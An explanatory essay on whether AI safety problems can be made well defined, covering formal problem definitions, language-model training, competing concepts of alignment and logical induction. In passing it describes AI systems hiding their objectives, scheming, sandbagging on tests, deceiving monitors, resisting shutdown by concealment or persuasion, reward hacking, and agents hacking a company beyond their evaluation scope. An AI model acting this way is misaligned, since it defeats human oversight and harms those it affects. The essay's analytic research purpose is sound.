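# Can AI safety problems be stated precisely enough to be solved?

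## What makes a problem well defined, and why safety problems are said not to be

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns AI alignment, the attempt to build systems that act on the values or wishes of the people they serve, though researchers dispute exactly what the term covers. Unusually for a technical field, its members disagree about whether anyone has yet stated its main problems. A mathematician working on a famous conjecture may fail, but she knows what a proof would have to prove. It is less clear what would count as success in getting a machine to "do what people intend".

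In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the written version of an October 2025 talk, Scott Aaronson suggested that stating a safety goal in mathematics might be "90% of the problem". Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist who had earlier worked on safety at OpenAI. Theorems in his field show how a weak but honest checker can catch a powerful, untrustworthy prover in a false claim by asking well-chosen questions. These theorems seem well suited to AI safety, but every one of them starts from a claim already written in mathematics, and Aaronson asked how one would write down "this AI will be nice and will do what I want".

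His hosts that day, the alignment team of UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), were more hopeful. Earlier in 2025 they had written that there are "now many well-defined problems" that bear directly on alignment. They thought the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists, and that most of these problems do not depend on one another. Yet they ended the same post with a list of open problems and admitted that many of them are "not concrete enough to work on yet". Several first need a definition, such as one of honesty that is distinct from mere correctness.

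The two positions are closer than they sound, because the Institute's claim is about pieces of the problem and Aaronson's is about the whole. He too has a collection of exact questions that he would like people to answer. It is still disputed whether solving the pieces would solve the problem people were worried about. The answer depends on what "well defined" means, which computer scientists were arguing about in the 1950s.

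### Problems that come with a test

John McCarthy's 1956 paper *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* calls a problem well defined if there is a test that can be applied to a proposed solution. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name, uses nearly the same definition but requires the test to be mechanical.

Factoring is a clear example of a well-defined problem. The task is to find the prime numbers whose product is a given number, say 8,633. If someone proposes 89 and 97, anyone can test the answer by multiplying them and checking that both are prime. The test doesn't require knowing how the answer was found, and nobody can reasonably dispute the result.

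A well-defined problem can still be too hard to solve in practice. Marvin Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), remarked that in one sense all well-defined problems are trivial, because a machine can try every possible answer until one passes the test. But this can take far too long; he estimated that a full search of chess would involve about 10^120 move choices. Computer scientists now count a method as practicable if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² small steps, so doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work. Factoring is well defined, but trying every possible divisor of an n-digit number takes up to about 10^(n/2) steps, so every two extra digits multiply the work by ten. Better methods exist, but nobody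 knows one that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. Factoring large numbers therefore remains unsolved in practice, and the RSA encryption system depends on that.

McCarthy's definition requires the test to confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but allows it to run forever on a wrong one. This allowance goes back to Alan Turing's work on the limits of computation. *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936) described an abstract computer, now known as the Turing machine, and proved that no such machine can decide for every statement of formal logic whether it is provable. A similar argument shows that no program can determine, from the text of any program, whether that program ever stops. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, loops forever if H reports that D stops, and stops if H reports that D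 never stops. H is then wrong about D, so H cannot exist. Questions like this are *undecidable*, meaning that no single algorithm answers them correctly for every input, though particular cases can be easy, such as a program that prints one line and ends.

In *Commentary on "The inversion ..."*, McCarthy (1982) explained that he had written the original paper to clarify the meaning of "problem". Its methods worked backwards from the test and used no knowledge of the world, and he recalled that this did not seem promising even at the time. He had also noted in the original paper that some worthwhile problems are not well defined, such as those that have more or less satisfactory answers but no way to decide, in a reasonable time, whether the answer in hand could be improved.

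### Problems that do not

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was mostly an illusion. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six marks of a well-structured problem. First, there is a definite criterion for testing solutions and a mechanical way to apply it. Second, the solver has a representation that can hold the starting point, the goal and every state in between. Third, the representation can also hold the moves from one state to another. Fourth, it can hold any knowledge the solver may pick up on the way. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation matches the laws of nature with complete accuracy. Sixth, all of this takes only a practical amount of computation.

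On Simon's account, almost no problem is well defined, not even chess. The best move is well defined in principle, but no one can compute it, so a chess program maximises an approximate score for positions. This score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. The program may find the move with the highest score and still lose the game. Simon concluded that it is little exaggeration to say the world contains only ill-structured problems, some of which people have formalised for a problem solver.

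Simon pointed out that people solve ill-structured problems all the time. An architect designing a house has no test for a good house at the start. She breaks the job into parts, such as the floor plan, the structure and the heating system, and finds a criterion for each part as she reaches it. For example, the heating must hold 70 degrees Fahrenheit indoors when it is 5 below zero outside. Simon found the same pattern in an old account of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which some fourteen departments each worked on a fairly well-structured part. The danger is that solvers neglect the interactions between the parts, so they may not notice when a later decision violates a requirement that an earlier one had met. The Admiralty needed round-table conferences to resolve these conflicts.

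Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, took a gloomier view the same year. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* separated "tame" problems, such as chess and mathematics, from "wicked" ones, such as poverty and crime. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Defining the problem of poverty requires a view of its causes, and that view largely determines the proposed remedy. A wicked problem also has no stopping rule, so planners stop because they run out of money, time or patience, not because they have reached the answer. There is no final test of a solution either, since the consequences of a policy keep arriving for decades. And every attempt counts, because planners cannot build a motorway through a city to see how it works and then restore the city to what it was.

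Simon's optimism depends on being able to check the finished work and repair it, as when the roof of a new house leaks and someone fixes it. Much of today's work on AI is similar, in that a company releases a model, users find a fault, and the company trains the next version differently. Rittel and Webber's description fits better if a system could one day resist repair, since people might then have no chance to learn from failures after the first serious one. Aaronson expressed a similar fear, that ideas known to work only empirically may fail when they are needed, against a system far more capable than its makers. Which description applies depends partly on facts about future systems, which a definition can't settle.

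### How a language model is trained

Most of the systems at issue today are language models. Because of how developers make them, nobody can look up what such a model is supposed to do.

An ordinary program can be given a *specification*, an exact statement of what it must or must not do. A specification for a sorting program might require the output to contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. A programmer then writes instructions to meet it. A language model is a neural network rather than a set of such instructions. The network is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.

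Training begins with random weights and a vast collection of text. In *pre-training*, the network predicts each token from the ones before it. If it gave the actual next token probability p, its loss is −log p, which is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. An automatic procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, describes the result as a general model that developers can adapt to particular tasks by *fine-tuning*, which is much quicker than pre-training. For instance, they might continue the training on examples of good answers to questions.

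The next stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a *reward function* gives each one a number. Training shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The goal of training is to find a policy π that maximizes the expected reward E[R] when actions come from π.

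Everything then depends on R. For a programming task, R can be the share of automatic tests that the code passes. Advice and conversation have no such check, so developers often ask people which of two answers is better, train a second network to predict those choices, and use its output as the reward. Minsky considered this kind of device in 1961. He called it a comparator, something that picks the better of two attempts, and pointed out that it does not make a problem well defined by itself, because it sets no goal. If its choices are consistent, it does define progress, and one can ask a machine to do its best in the time available. Developers train assistants to be helpful in roughly this way, since they can tell that one version is better than another but cannot say what a finished one would be.

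### Three questions for a precise statement

A precise version of a safety problem can be judged by whether its terms are fixed, whether there is a test for recognising a solution, and whether it is faithful. A version that meets the first two conditions is well defined in McCarthy's sense. The third comes from Simon's complaint that people confuse the idealised problem with the actual one. A *faithful statement* is a precise version whose solution would remove the worry that prompted it.

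A problem can be well defined without being faithful to the concern behind it, as Aaronson's best-known work in the area shows. Teachers wanted to know whether students had used a language model to write their essays. He turned this into the problem of choosing the model's words so that the text is as good as before but someone with a secret key can recognise it. His solution relies on the model giving probabilities for the next token, which leaves some choice open. At each step, the key and the preceding words determine a number r between 0 and 1 for every candidate token. The scheme picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave it. To anyone without the key, the numbers look random, and each token comes up exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers for the tokens in an essay and see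 that they are closer to 1 than chance would produce. Aaronson said that, given enough text, this detection method can give more than 99.9 percent confidence.

The terms of that problem are fixed, and a mathematician can check both properties. But a student can remove the signal by asking for the essay in French and putting it through a translation program, so a solution would leave the worry in place for students who do this. A version more faithful to the worry would require a mark on the ideas themselves that survives translation and paraphrase. Aaronson wants someone to solve that version too, but he also asks how one would formalise it, so its terms are not yet fixed.

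No mechanical test can settle whether a definition is faithful, because faithfulness is a relation between a formula and an informal idea, and a proof can only connect one formula with another. People can still have good evidence. In 1936, Turing supplied a mathematical definition for "calculable by finite means", an intuition that, as he wrote, needed a more explicit definition. The logician Alonzo Church had just supplied another that looked entirely different, and Turing outlined a proof that the two were equivalent. When independent attempts to capture an idea agree, it is hard to believe that both have missed it. This was *formalisation*, the replacement of an informal notion by a mathematical definition, at its most successful. It is a demanding standard for safety research, but it shows that people can sometimes turn an intuition into a definition and argue rationally about whether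 the definition is right.

### The three problems most often called ill-defined

In their widely cited paper *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark divided the field's technical work into four areas and attached a plain question to three of them. For verification, the question is whether the builders built the system right, meaning that it provably has the formal properties they wanted. For validity, it is whether they built the right system, since one that meets all its formal requirements may still behave in ways nobody wants. For control, it is whether people can fix the system if they built it wrong. The fourth area, security, is about manipulation by outsiders. Researchers in the older field of computer security already usually state their problems exactly, by specifying what the attacker can do and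 what the attacker must not achieve.

Verification is the closest of the four to being well defined, because it starts from a specification. Validity is the same question as faithfulness. The three problems that researchers most often call ill-defined come from the gap between verification and validity, and from the question of control.

One question is how a system, or its builders, can establish what a person intended. Burden gives the example of a system that is told to solve world hunger and kills people when they become hungry. If the written goal is to reduce the number of hungry people to zero, its terms are fairly clear and a census can test whether it has been met, but the system can meet it by killing people. Adding a clause against killing would rule out this case but not other harmful ways of meeting the goal, and no one has a complete list of the clauses needed.

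Unanticipated behaviour is hard for a related reason. A proof covers only the properties somebody wrote down, and a test covers only the situations somebody thought to try. People want to know that the system will do nothing terrible in any situation it meets, but that statement doesn't describe the situations or define "terrible".

The last problem is correction. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down and does not work against them. A button that cuts the power is easy to specify and test on a bench. "Does not work against them" is harder to specify, because a capable system could leave the button intact but hide the evidence that would make someone press it, or talk the operators out of pressing it.

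These worries are older than language models. According to Burden's history, much of the field's early formal work, before about 2014, dealt with how hard it is to specify goals, predict what a very capable system would do, and keep it open to correction. Researchers at the time reasoned about idealised agents that maximise a mathematical quantity, because they had no actual system to examine.

### A field without a paradigm

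People who work on alignment often call their subject "pre-paradigmatic". The word comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. His book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) described how researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, a body of past achievements that shows them what a problem looks like and what counts as a solution. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each start again from the foundations and dispute which facts matter. Kuhn's examples include the study of light before Newton. He called most research within a paradigm puzzle-solving, and added that the most pressing problems, such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace, are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution.

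The description fits alignment in one respect that Aaronson had noticed before his 2025 talk. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, he said that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experimental data, because researchers need some external way to find out when they are wrong. For decades alignment had neither, and much of it struck him as close to theology. He changed his mind about joining the field when systems like GPT arrived and people could try things on them. By 2025 he described the field's progress as amazing but almost entirely empirical. By his own criterion that is enough for a science to move forward, but it does not provide a theory for predicting whether the results carry over to much stronger systems.

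Calling the field "pre-paradigmatic" can also serve as an excuse for not yet asking for definite results. The Institute partially answers this by seeking to hand out subproblems from fields with their own paradigms, such as complexity theory and game theory, where specialists already agree on what counts as a solution. That seems right as far as it goes, though specialists can test a solution to a subproblem without being able to guarantee that the subproblem captures the original safety problem. One commenter on the UK AISI post described where the approach might fail. Small fuzzy notions can perhaps be formalised by taking the background for granted, but a notion like "systematic human error" may grow to include the whole alignment problem, and would then be too large to define first and apply afterwards.

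Aaronson himself argues for working on the pieces by comparing AI safety to P versus NP, the great unsolved question of his field, which asks roughly whether a computer can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Researchers have already solved many problems that, as far as he can tell, they would have had to solve on any route to the answer. He told Filan that he saw work on making language models safer in the same way, as steps along what looks like the right path, with no way of knowing how long the path is.

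## Alignment: one word for several problems

Aaronson's picture of steps along a path assumes that researchers have the same goal. Many call that goal "alignment", but they use the word for different problems, and work that counts as progress on one problem may be considered dangerous under another definition.

In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) start from the point that to be aligned is to be aligned with something, so a definition of AI alignment has to say what must match what. Published definitions tend to do this only in passing, with phrases such as "human values" or "intended goals". Jha and colleagues distinguish three concepts behind these phrases and argue that work towards one can set back work towards another.

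### Three concepts of alignment

The most modest concept of alignment is called task reliability. Here, an AI system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want it to do. OpenAI used the word this way in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper described language models as not aligned with their users because they can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text. A solution would be a system that does its tasks as competently as possible. Developers can check this by setting tasks and scoring the results, if they can judge the answers.

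A system is misaligned in the sense of social judiciousness if its outputs, in the settings where people use it, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. A video site's recommendation program may be reliable, because it maximises clicks as its designers wished, but not judicious, because it leaves viewers addicted or politically polarised. Social scientists could measure the polarisation, but they would have to separate the program's effect from everything else that changed, and they could not determine from their data which trends are undesirable.

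The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in discussions of how to avoid an AI takeover. A system is misaligned in this sense if it steers events in the real world towards outcomes people do not want. The fear is that a future system more capable than its makers would have reason to hide its real objective until nobody could interfere. A solution would be a system whose real objective is safe. Good behaviour is weak evidence of a safe objective, because a system hiding its objective would also behave well. Nobody yet has an agreed test that gives stronger evidence.

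People with different concepts of alignment can disagree about whether to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as if they were facts. Someone worried about misinformation would welcome a training method that reduces it, but someone worried about takeover may not, because the method makes the model more competent, perhaps including its understanding of its own situation. A model with hostile aims and a more accurate picture of how people monitor it could deceive them more effectively, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Jha and colleagues have not measured this effect. They suggest testing how much methods that reduce hallucination also increase the abilities a model would need for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend.

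The example does not support their conclusion that no single ideal could unite the three concepts. They compare the concepts to "red all over" and "green all over", which cannot both be true of one object. But when a method helps one aim and harms another, there is a trade-off, and other methods may still achieve both aims. A heavier car, for example, protects its passengers better and burns more fuel, yet engineers still design cars that are both safe and economical.

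Their point about what a test has to cover is stronger. Let D(a) mean that the system does action a, and W(a) that its developers want it to. Then "everything it does is wanted" is D(a) → W(a) for every a, and "it does nothing unwanted" is ¬W(a) → ¬D(a) for every a. These are logically equivalent, but in practice people check them over different sets of actions. Developers can list tasks to test whether a model does what they want, but to test whether it avoids everything they don't want, they would need to list all the ways it could go wrong. A model can therefore improve on the listed tasks and get worse elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than its GPT-4.5 on a test of facts about people.

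The ambiguity matters outside research too. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" and calls for appropriate technical tools to evaluate models, without specifying which kind of alignment. An auditor looking for demographic bias needs different methods from one looking for an ability to self-replicate, but both could say they were testing alignment. The safety and ethics researchers who might resolve the ambiguity mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83 percent of co-authorship links stayed within one of the two fields. They classified papers by keyword and measured co-authorship, which cannot show whether the fields' aims conflict.

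### Motives, values and delegation

Some researchers define alignment narrowly so that they can work on it. In 2018 Paul Christiano, known for his work on training models with human feedback, proposed that an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Suppose an assistant buys his employer apples because he believes she likes them, but she prefers oranges. He is aligned with her in this sense, and better information would correct his mistake without changing his motives. The definition separates motives from knowledge and ability, and from the question of which wishes are good.

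A solution would be a method for building powerful systems with the right motive. It is unclear who could check the motive. An assistant might buy apples to please his employer or only because he wants them himself, and the purchase would look the same. Christiano called his own definition extremely imprecise, because neither "trying" nor "what the operator wants" has a settled meaning for a machine, but he expected a more precise concept to lie underneath. Even with a perfect solution, a well-meaning system could make a disastrous error, such as building an unaligned successor. Critics feared that the narrow definition would make other urgent problems, such as protecting people's values from manipulation, look secondary.

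Christiano set aside the question of what people ought to want, but Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, made it central in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He considered several things a system might be aligned with, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) later restated as instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. A system that follows instructions literally would turn King Midas's food to gold, because he asked that everything he touched become gold. One that follows intentions would avoid this, but intentions can be misinformed, irrational or unethical, as *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out. Revealed preferences, which are the ones people's choices display, supply plenty of data, but a click on a link does not show that the reader benefited from it. Informed preferences are what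 a person would want if she knew more and reasoned better, and interests are what is in fact good for her, but satisfying either may harm other people. Moral values can take those people into account, but people disagree about moral values.

Targets later in this list come closer to what people care about, but the tests for them are weaker. In this report's terms, they are more faithful but less well defined. An observer can usually tell whether a system followed an instruction, but can't observe what a person would prefer if she were better informed.

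Gabriel looked for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and for fair ways of choosing them, rather than trying to identify the true morality. Success would then depend on the judgement of the people who have to live with the system. He also doubted that engineers can solve the technical problem first and add the values later. Reinforcement learning maximises total reward, so it fits moral theories based on maximising some good, such as happiness. A right that no amount of benefit to others can override is harder to express as part of that total.

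LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, takes a definition from economics, where a "principal" delegates work to an "agent", as shareholders do to a manager. The manager may want something different from the shareholders or know things they do not. Similarly, a value alignment problem can arise whenever a person delegates a task to an AI system and either the system's objective function differs from the person's true objective or there is an imbalance of information between them. A hospital might therefore have the problem even with a diagnostic program whose objective is exactly right, if its doctors cannot tell whether a diagnosis is sound.

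LaCroix adds that a system usually has more than one principal. Some police forces use programs that forecast crime from arrest records, which partly reflect where officers patrolled. The forecasts may satisfy the police but not the residents of a heavily policed district. Since a system can be aligned with one group and misaligned with another, LaCroix calls talk of "solving" alignment a category mistake. Institutions have to keep deciding how much alignment is enough, for whom, and what to give up for it. The task is easier when the objective is exact and few people have a stake in it, as with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

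The Effective Altruism Forum post *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* makes a similar criticism and compares alignment to marriage and geopolitics, which people manage but never finish. One commenter replied that a system generally competent at managing such things would be a solution to them. That seems right, since a thermostat solves the problem of keeping a room warm even though the weather never stops changing.

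### Solving, handling and avoiding

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, tried to say what a solution would consist of. He focuses on superintelligent AI, meaning systems far better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. He starts from two goals, safety and benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways neither users nor designers intended and end up dominant, with humans sidelined or dead. Benefits means access to most of the good that superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases.

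People fail on the alignment problem if they lose control. They avoid it if they never build superintelligent agents, and so far nobody has built any. They handle it if they build such agents and keep control but cannot safely draw on the agents' main abilities, perhaps because they can trust the agents only with mathematics. They solve it if they keep control, gain the benefits and can safely draw on those abilities. Avoiding or handling the problem may also bring the benefits, through narrower systems or enhanced human thinking. Carlsmith thinks people should accept a safe outcome without the benefits if they have to.

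This standard is weaker than the word "solve" suggests. It does not require that people stay safe permanently, that the same techniques work for still more capable systems, or that the AI share all human values. One company could meet it while a rogue system from elsewhere was already at large. The standard therefore doesn't capture the worry about whether humanity will keep control, and Carlsmith says meeting it is far from enough on its own. He chose it because people who met it would have safe, superintelligent help with the remaining problems.

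Nearly everyone would recognize a flagrant loss of control, but by then the test would be of little use. Success is harder to confirm. Developers would need to know how well a system performs at its best to be sure they could draw on its main abilities, and the system might deliberately underperform.

| Agenda | What "aligned" or "solved" means | Test of success, and who could apply it |
|---|---|---|
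| Task reliability (Jha and colleagues) | The system does what developers or users want | Scores on tasks; developers, where they can judge the answers |
| Social judiciousness (Jha and colleagues) | The system in use does not worsen society | Measured social effects; researchers, once people agree which effects are bad |
| Takeover avoidance (Jha and colleagues) | The system's real objective is safe | No agreed test |
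| Christiano | The system is trying to do what its operator wants | Would need a way to identify motives apart from behaviour |
| Gabriel | The system follows principles from a fair process | Endorsement on reflection by the people affected |
| LaCroix | The system is aligned enough, for stated people, at a stated cost | Continuing review by institutions, open to challenge |
| Carlsmith | People keep control and can safely use superintelligent agents | Failure would be obvious; success depends on knowing the agents' full abilities |

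### What the agendas list as problems

Research groups usually include a list of problems in their published agendas, and these lists have changed in character over the past decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, had five, as Roytburg and Miller recount, and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to finish sooner (negative side effects) or switch off its camera so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). Its owners cannot inspect everything it does (scalable oversight). It should not experiment by putting a wet mop in an electric socket (safe exploration), or rely in an office on habits it learned in a factory (robustness to distributional shift). Each problem suggests an experiment, such as training a system in one setting and measuring its performance in another. *Unsolved Problems in ML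 Safety*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), made alignment one of four headings, alongside robustness, monitoring and the hazards that surround a system in use, such as cyberattacks.

*Orthodox Problems* (2025), from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists thirteen problems, based on a 2023 list by a researcher known as davidad, and counts the current agendas that address each. The most agendas, 29, address the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over correctly to new situations. The防 danger that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors is next with 26, followed by the difficulty of specifying human values with 24. Only six agendas address corrigibility, and none addresses the possibility that any plan sufficient to solve alignment would be too complex for people to verify.

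Only some of these entries are problems in McCarthy's sense. For example, researchers can test whether a particular goal carries over to a new situation. But "Corrigibility is anti-natural" is a hypothesis about capable agents, which researchers might confirm or refute but could not solve. "Someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first" is a forecast about companies and governments, and a technical result alone would not settle it.

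The counts also don't measure progress. Arb Research, which produces the review, spent about two hours on each entry and admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind someone can already write a paper on. A high count therefore shows where researchers have found something to do. Some work also falls outside the counts. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated that more than a hundred people were working on evaluations, which test what models can do. It called evaluations "a barometer for risk" and matched them to none of the orthodox problems.

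### Großmann's case against solving alignment

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the variety of definitions. Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that alignment is not well defined, that nobody can solve it in general where it is defined, and that solving it where it looks solvable would not make society safe. He is attacking the idea that people could solve alignment once and for all and then safely carry on, which he finds in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's demand that AI development stop until someone has solved the problem.

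Großmann's argument about definition begins with intentions. Nobody can observe them directly, and the word can refer to an instruction, a broader goal, an expected result or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless people fix the relevant intention before they know the outcome, they can describe almost any harm afterwards as unintended. Calling the system misaligned would then explain every failure, and no evidence could count against the claim. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. It might well have been aligned by the standards of the time. If transformers later did severe harm, people judging by consequences would have to call the old system misaligned. He prefers the rule in negligence law, where courts judge an action by what the person could have known at the time.

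When the intention does exist beforehand, people can test for misalignment. During a hacking evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes one agent's statement that the exploit was "outside intended scope". Investigators could compare the attack with that scope without first asking how much harm it did.

Often, though, nobody has considered the situation in advance. Carlsmith describes a company whose written rules imply that its model should lie about its safety features when it believes a terrorist is questioning it. The people who wrote the rules never thought about this case, so it is hard to say what they intended. He suggests focusing on behaviour they would have strongly rejected after a little reflection, which settles flagrant cases such as killing everyone. This approach can meet Großmann's condition if the people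 judging do not know how things turned out.

Fixing an intention still leaves open what the target should be. Großmann separates this question from two other problems: it is hard to find out what people want, and what they want changes. AI systems may cause some of that change. If years of using assistants make people more willing to let AI act alone, the assistants have changed the standard by which people judge them.

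Großmann argues that even if someone specifies the target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. He points to monitors that miss things, training that rewards an imperfect proxy, and results on the computational difficulty of verification. He also argues that useful and harmful knowledge overlap. For example, a model might recognise an unknown flaw in a cryptographic library and write code that avoids it, and the unusual workaround could show an attacker where the flaw is. Rare failures also add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail a hundred times a day if people use it a hundred million times a day.

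Großmann's last argument is that alignment does not compose: even if each system meets its target, aligned parts need not make an aligned whole. In one experiment he cites, researchers counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion, and found that pressure to conform could drive a whole population of agents to the opposite opinion. In another, organisations of several models trained on the written principles of Anthropic's Claude met business goals better than single models but did worse on ethics. Großmann concedes that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned at the start, so they illustrate the claim without proving it. He also gives the example of an assistant that helps a small hacking group with unfamiliar software by explaining the architecture, interpreting some logs and adapting some code. Each piece of help could be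 permissible, but together they could enable an attack that the group would otherwise have abandoned.

### What survives the criticism

Großmann grants that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. By "not solvable" he means that there is no general guarantee for open-ended use. That is an objection to anyone who expects a guarantee of permanent safety, but Carlsmith's definition of a solution does not require one. The argument from insufficiency does not refute the narrower definitions either, because a method can solve the problem it was designed for without solving others. Christiano, for example, never claimed that good motives would be enough.

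Disagreement over values is harder to answer. Großmann describes Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025) as accepting that values differ and proposing to align AI with principles from a fair process. He finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the difficulty to defining a fair process. Majority voting illustrates the problem. Suppose three equal groups must choose whether an assistant should help with a dangerous hobby, warn the user or refuse. One group ranks the options help, warn, refuse; another, warn, refuse, help; and the third, refuse, help, warn. Two thirds then prefer helping to warning, two thirds prefer warning to refusing, and two thirds prefer refusing to helping, so whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer a different one.

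Moving the difficulty can still be progress, because people have stated some questions about procedures exactly. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote down a few conditions that a fair method of combining rankings should meet, and proved that with three or more options no method meets them all. Anyone with the training can check the proof, but it does not establish which condition to give up. A fair process would also have to govern how people apply the principles it produces. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial portion of the data in which people label the better of two answers.

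A field with a vague name can still have precise problems. Doctors have no agreed definition of health, but they can test whether a drug lowers blood pressure. Similarly, researchers can test whether training against hallucination makes a model better at deceiving its monitors without first agreeing on what alignment is. It helps if they follow the advice of Jha and colleagues to name the system and the standard each time they use the word. But the comparison with medicine gives no reason to think that the precise question is the important one. Doctors know that lower blood pressure prevents strokes because they have followed patients for decades. Nobody has such records for superintelligent systems, so for now researchers can only argue that solving a precise problem will make the future safer.

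## Logical uncertainty: an informal problem that got a definition and a solution

In 2016 a group of safety researchers gave a vague question an exact definition and solved the problem they had defined. Enough time has passed to judge how useful the solution has been.

The question was how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has had time to settle. Suppose someone has a program that reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, but hasn't run it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with not knowing how a coin landed, because enough thinking would reveal the digit but not the coin's result. Until then the person has to guess, and ordinary probability theory doesn't help. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is odd, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is odd, because a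 provable statement is implied by every statement. A perfectly rational reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The mathematician I. J. Good had recognised this difficulty by 1950.

The authors wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In the 2016 talk *Logical induction progress in AI alignment*, Critch presented the result as part of MIRI's effort to reason about highly advanced AI systems before they exist. Such systems would have to reason about programs that take too long to run, including themselves, and about people who also have limited time to think. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. An AI system that learns people's wishes by watching them shouldn't conclude that the player wanted to lose, because she may not have worked out where the move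 would lead.

### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear what would count as a solution. Earlier writers had mostly listed features that good reasoning ought to have, and the paper collects seventeen of them. It bases its definition on one, that nobody should be able to make unlimited money by betting against a good reasoner. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had used a similar idea to justify probability theory, arguing that people whose probabilities break its laws will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows just one theorem that the reasoner doesn't can guarantee a profit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limited the bookmaker's computing power.

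In an imagined market that opens once a day, a share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets a price for every claim and must buy or sell at that price, so a price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives the claim a 75 percent probability. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of basic arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

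The traders are efficient computer programs, meaning that their running time on day n is polynomial in n. Each day, a trader writes a rule stating how many shares to buy or sell at each possible price. The rule must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the order. The claim "this claim costs less than 50 cents today" shows why. At 40 cents it is true and too cheap, and at 60 cents it is false and too expensive. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at every other price would trade at every price, whereas a continuous rule that both buys and sells must pass through a price where it does neither. A reasoner that meets the definition ends up pricing such claims extremely close to 50 cents.

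The definition also has to say what it means to beat the market. Let D_n be the theorems published by day n, and let T_i be the trader's order on day i, including the cash it paid or received. A "world" W is an assignment of true or false to every claim, and W(T_1 + … + T_n) is what the trader's holdings would be worth if W were correct. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of values

{ W(T_1 + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with D_n }

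has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader risks only a limited loss and its possible gains have no limit. Without the limit on losses, a trader with endless credit could profit from perfectly sensible prices by doubling its bet after every loss. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader exploits.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader is never more than $4.50 down. By day 1,000 it is $500 ahead, and its profit can keep growing indefinitely, so these prices fail the test.

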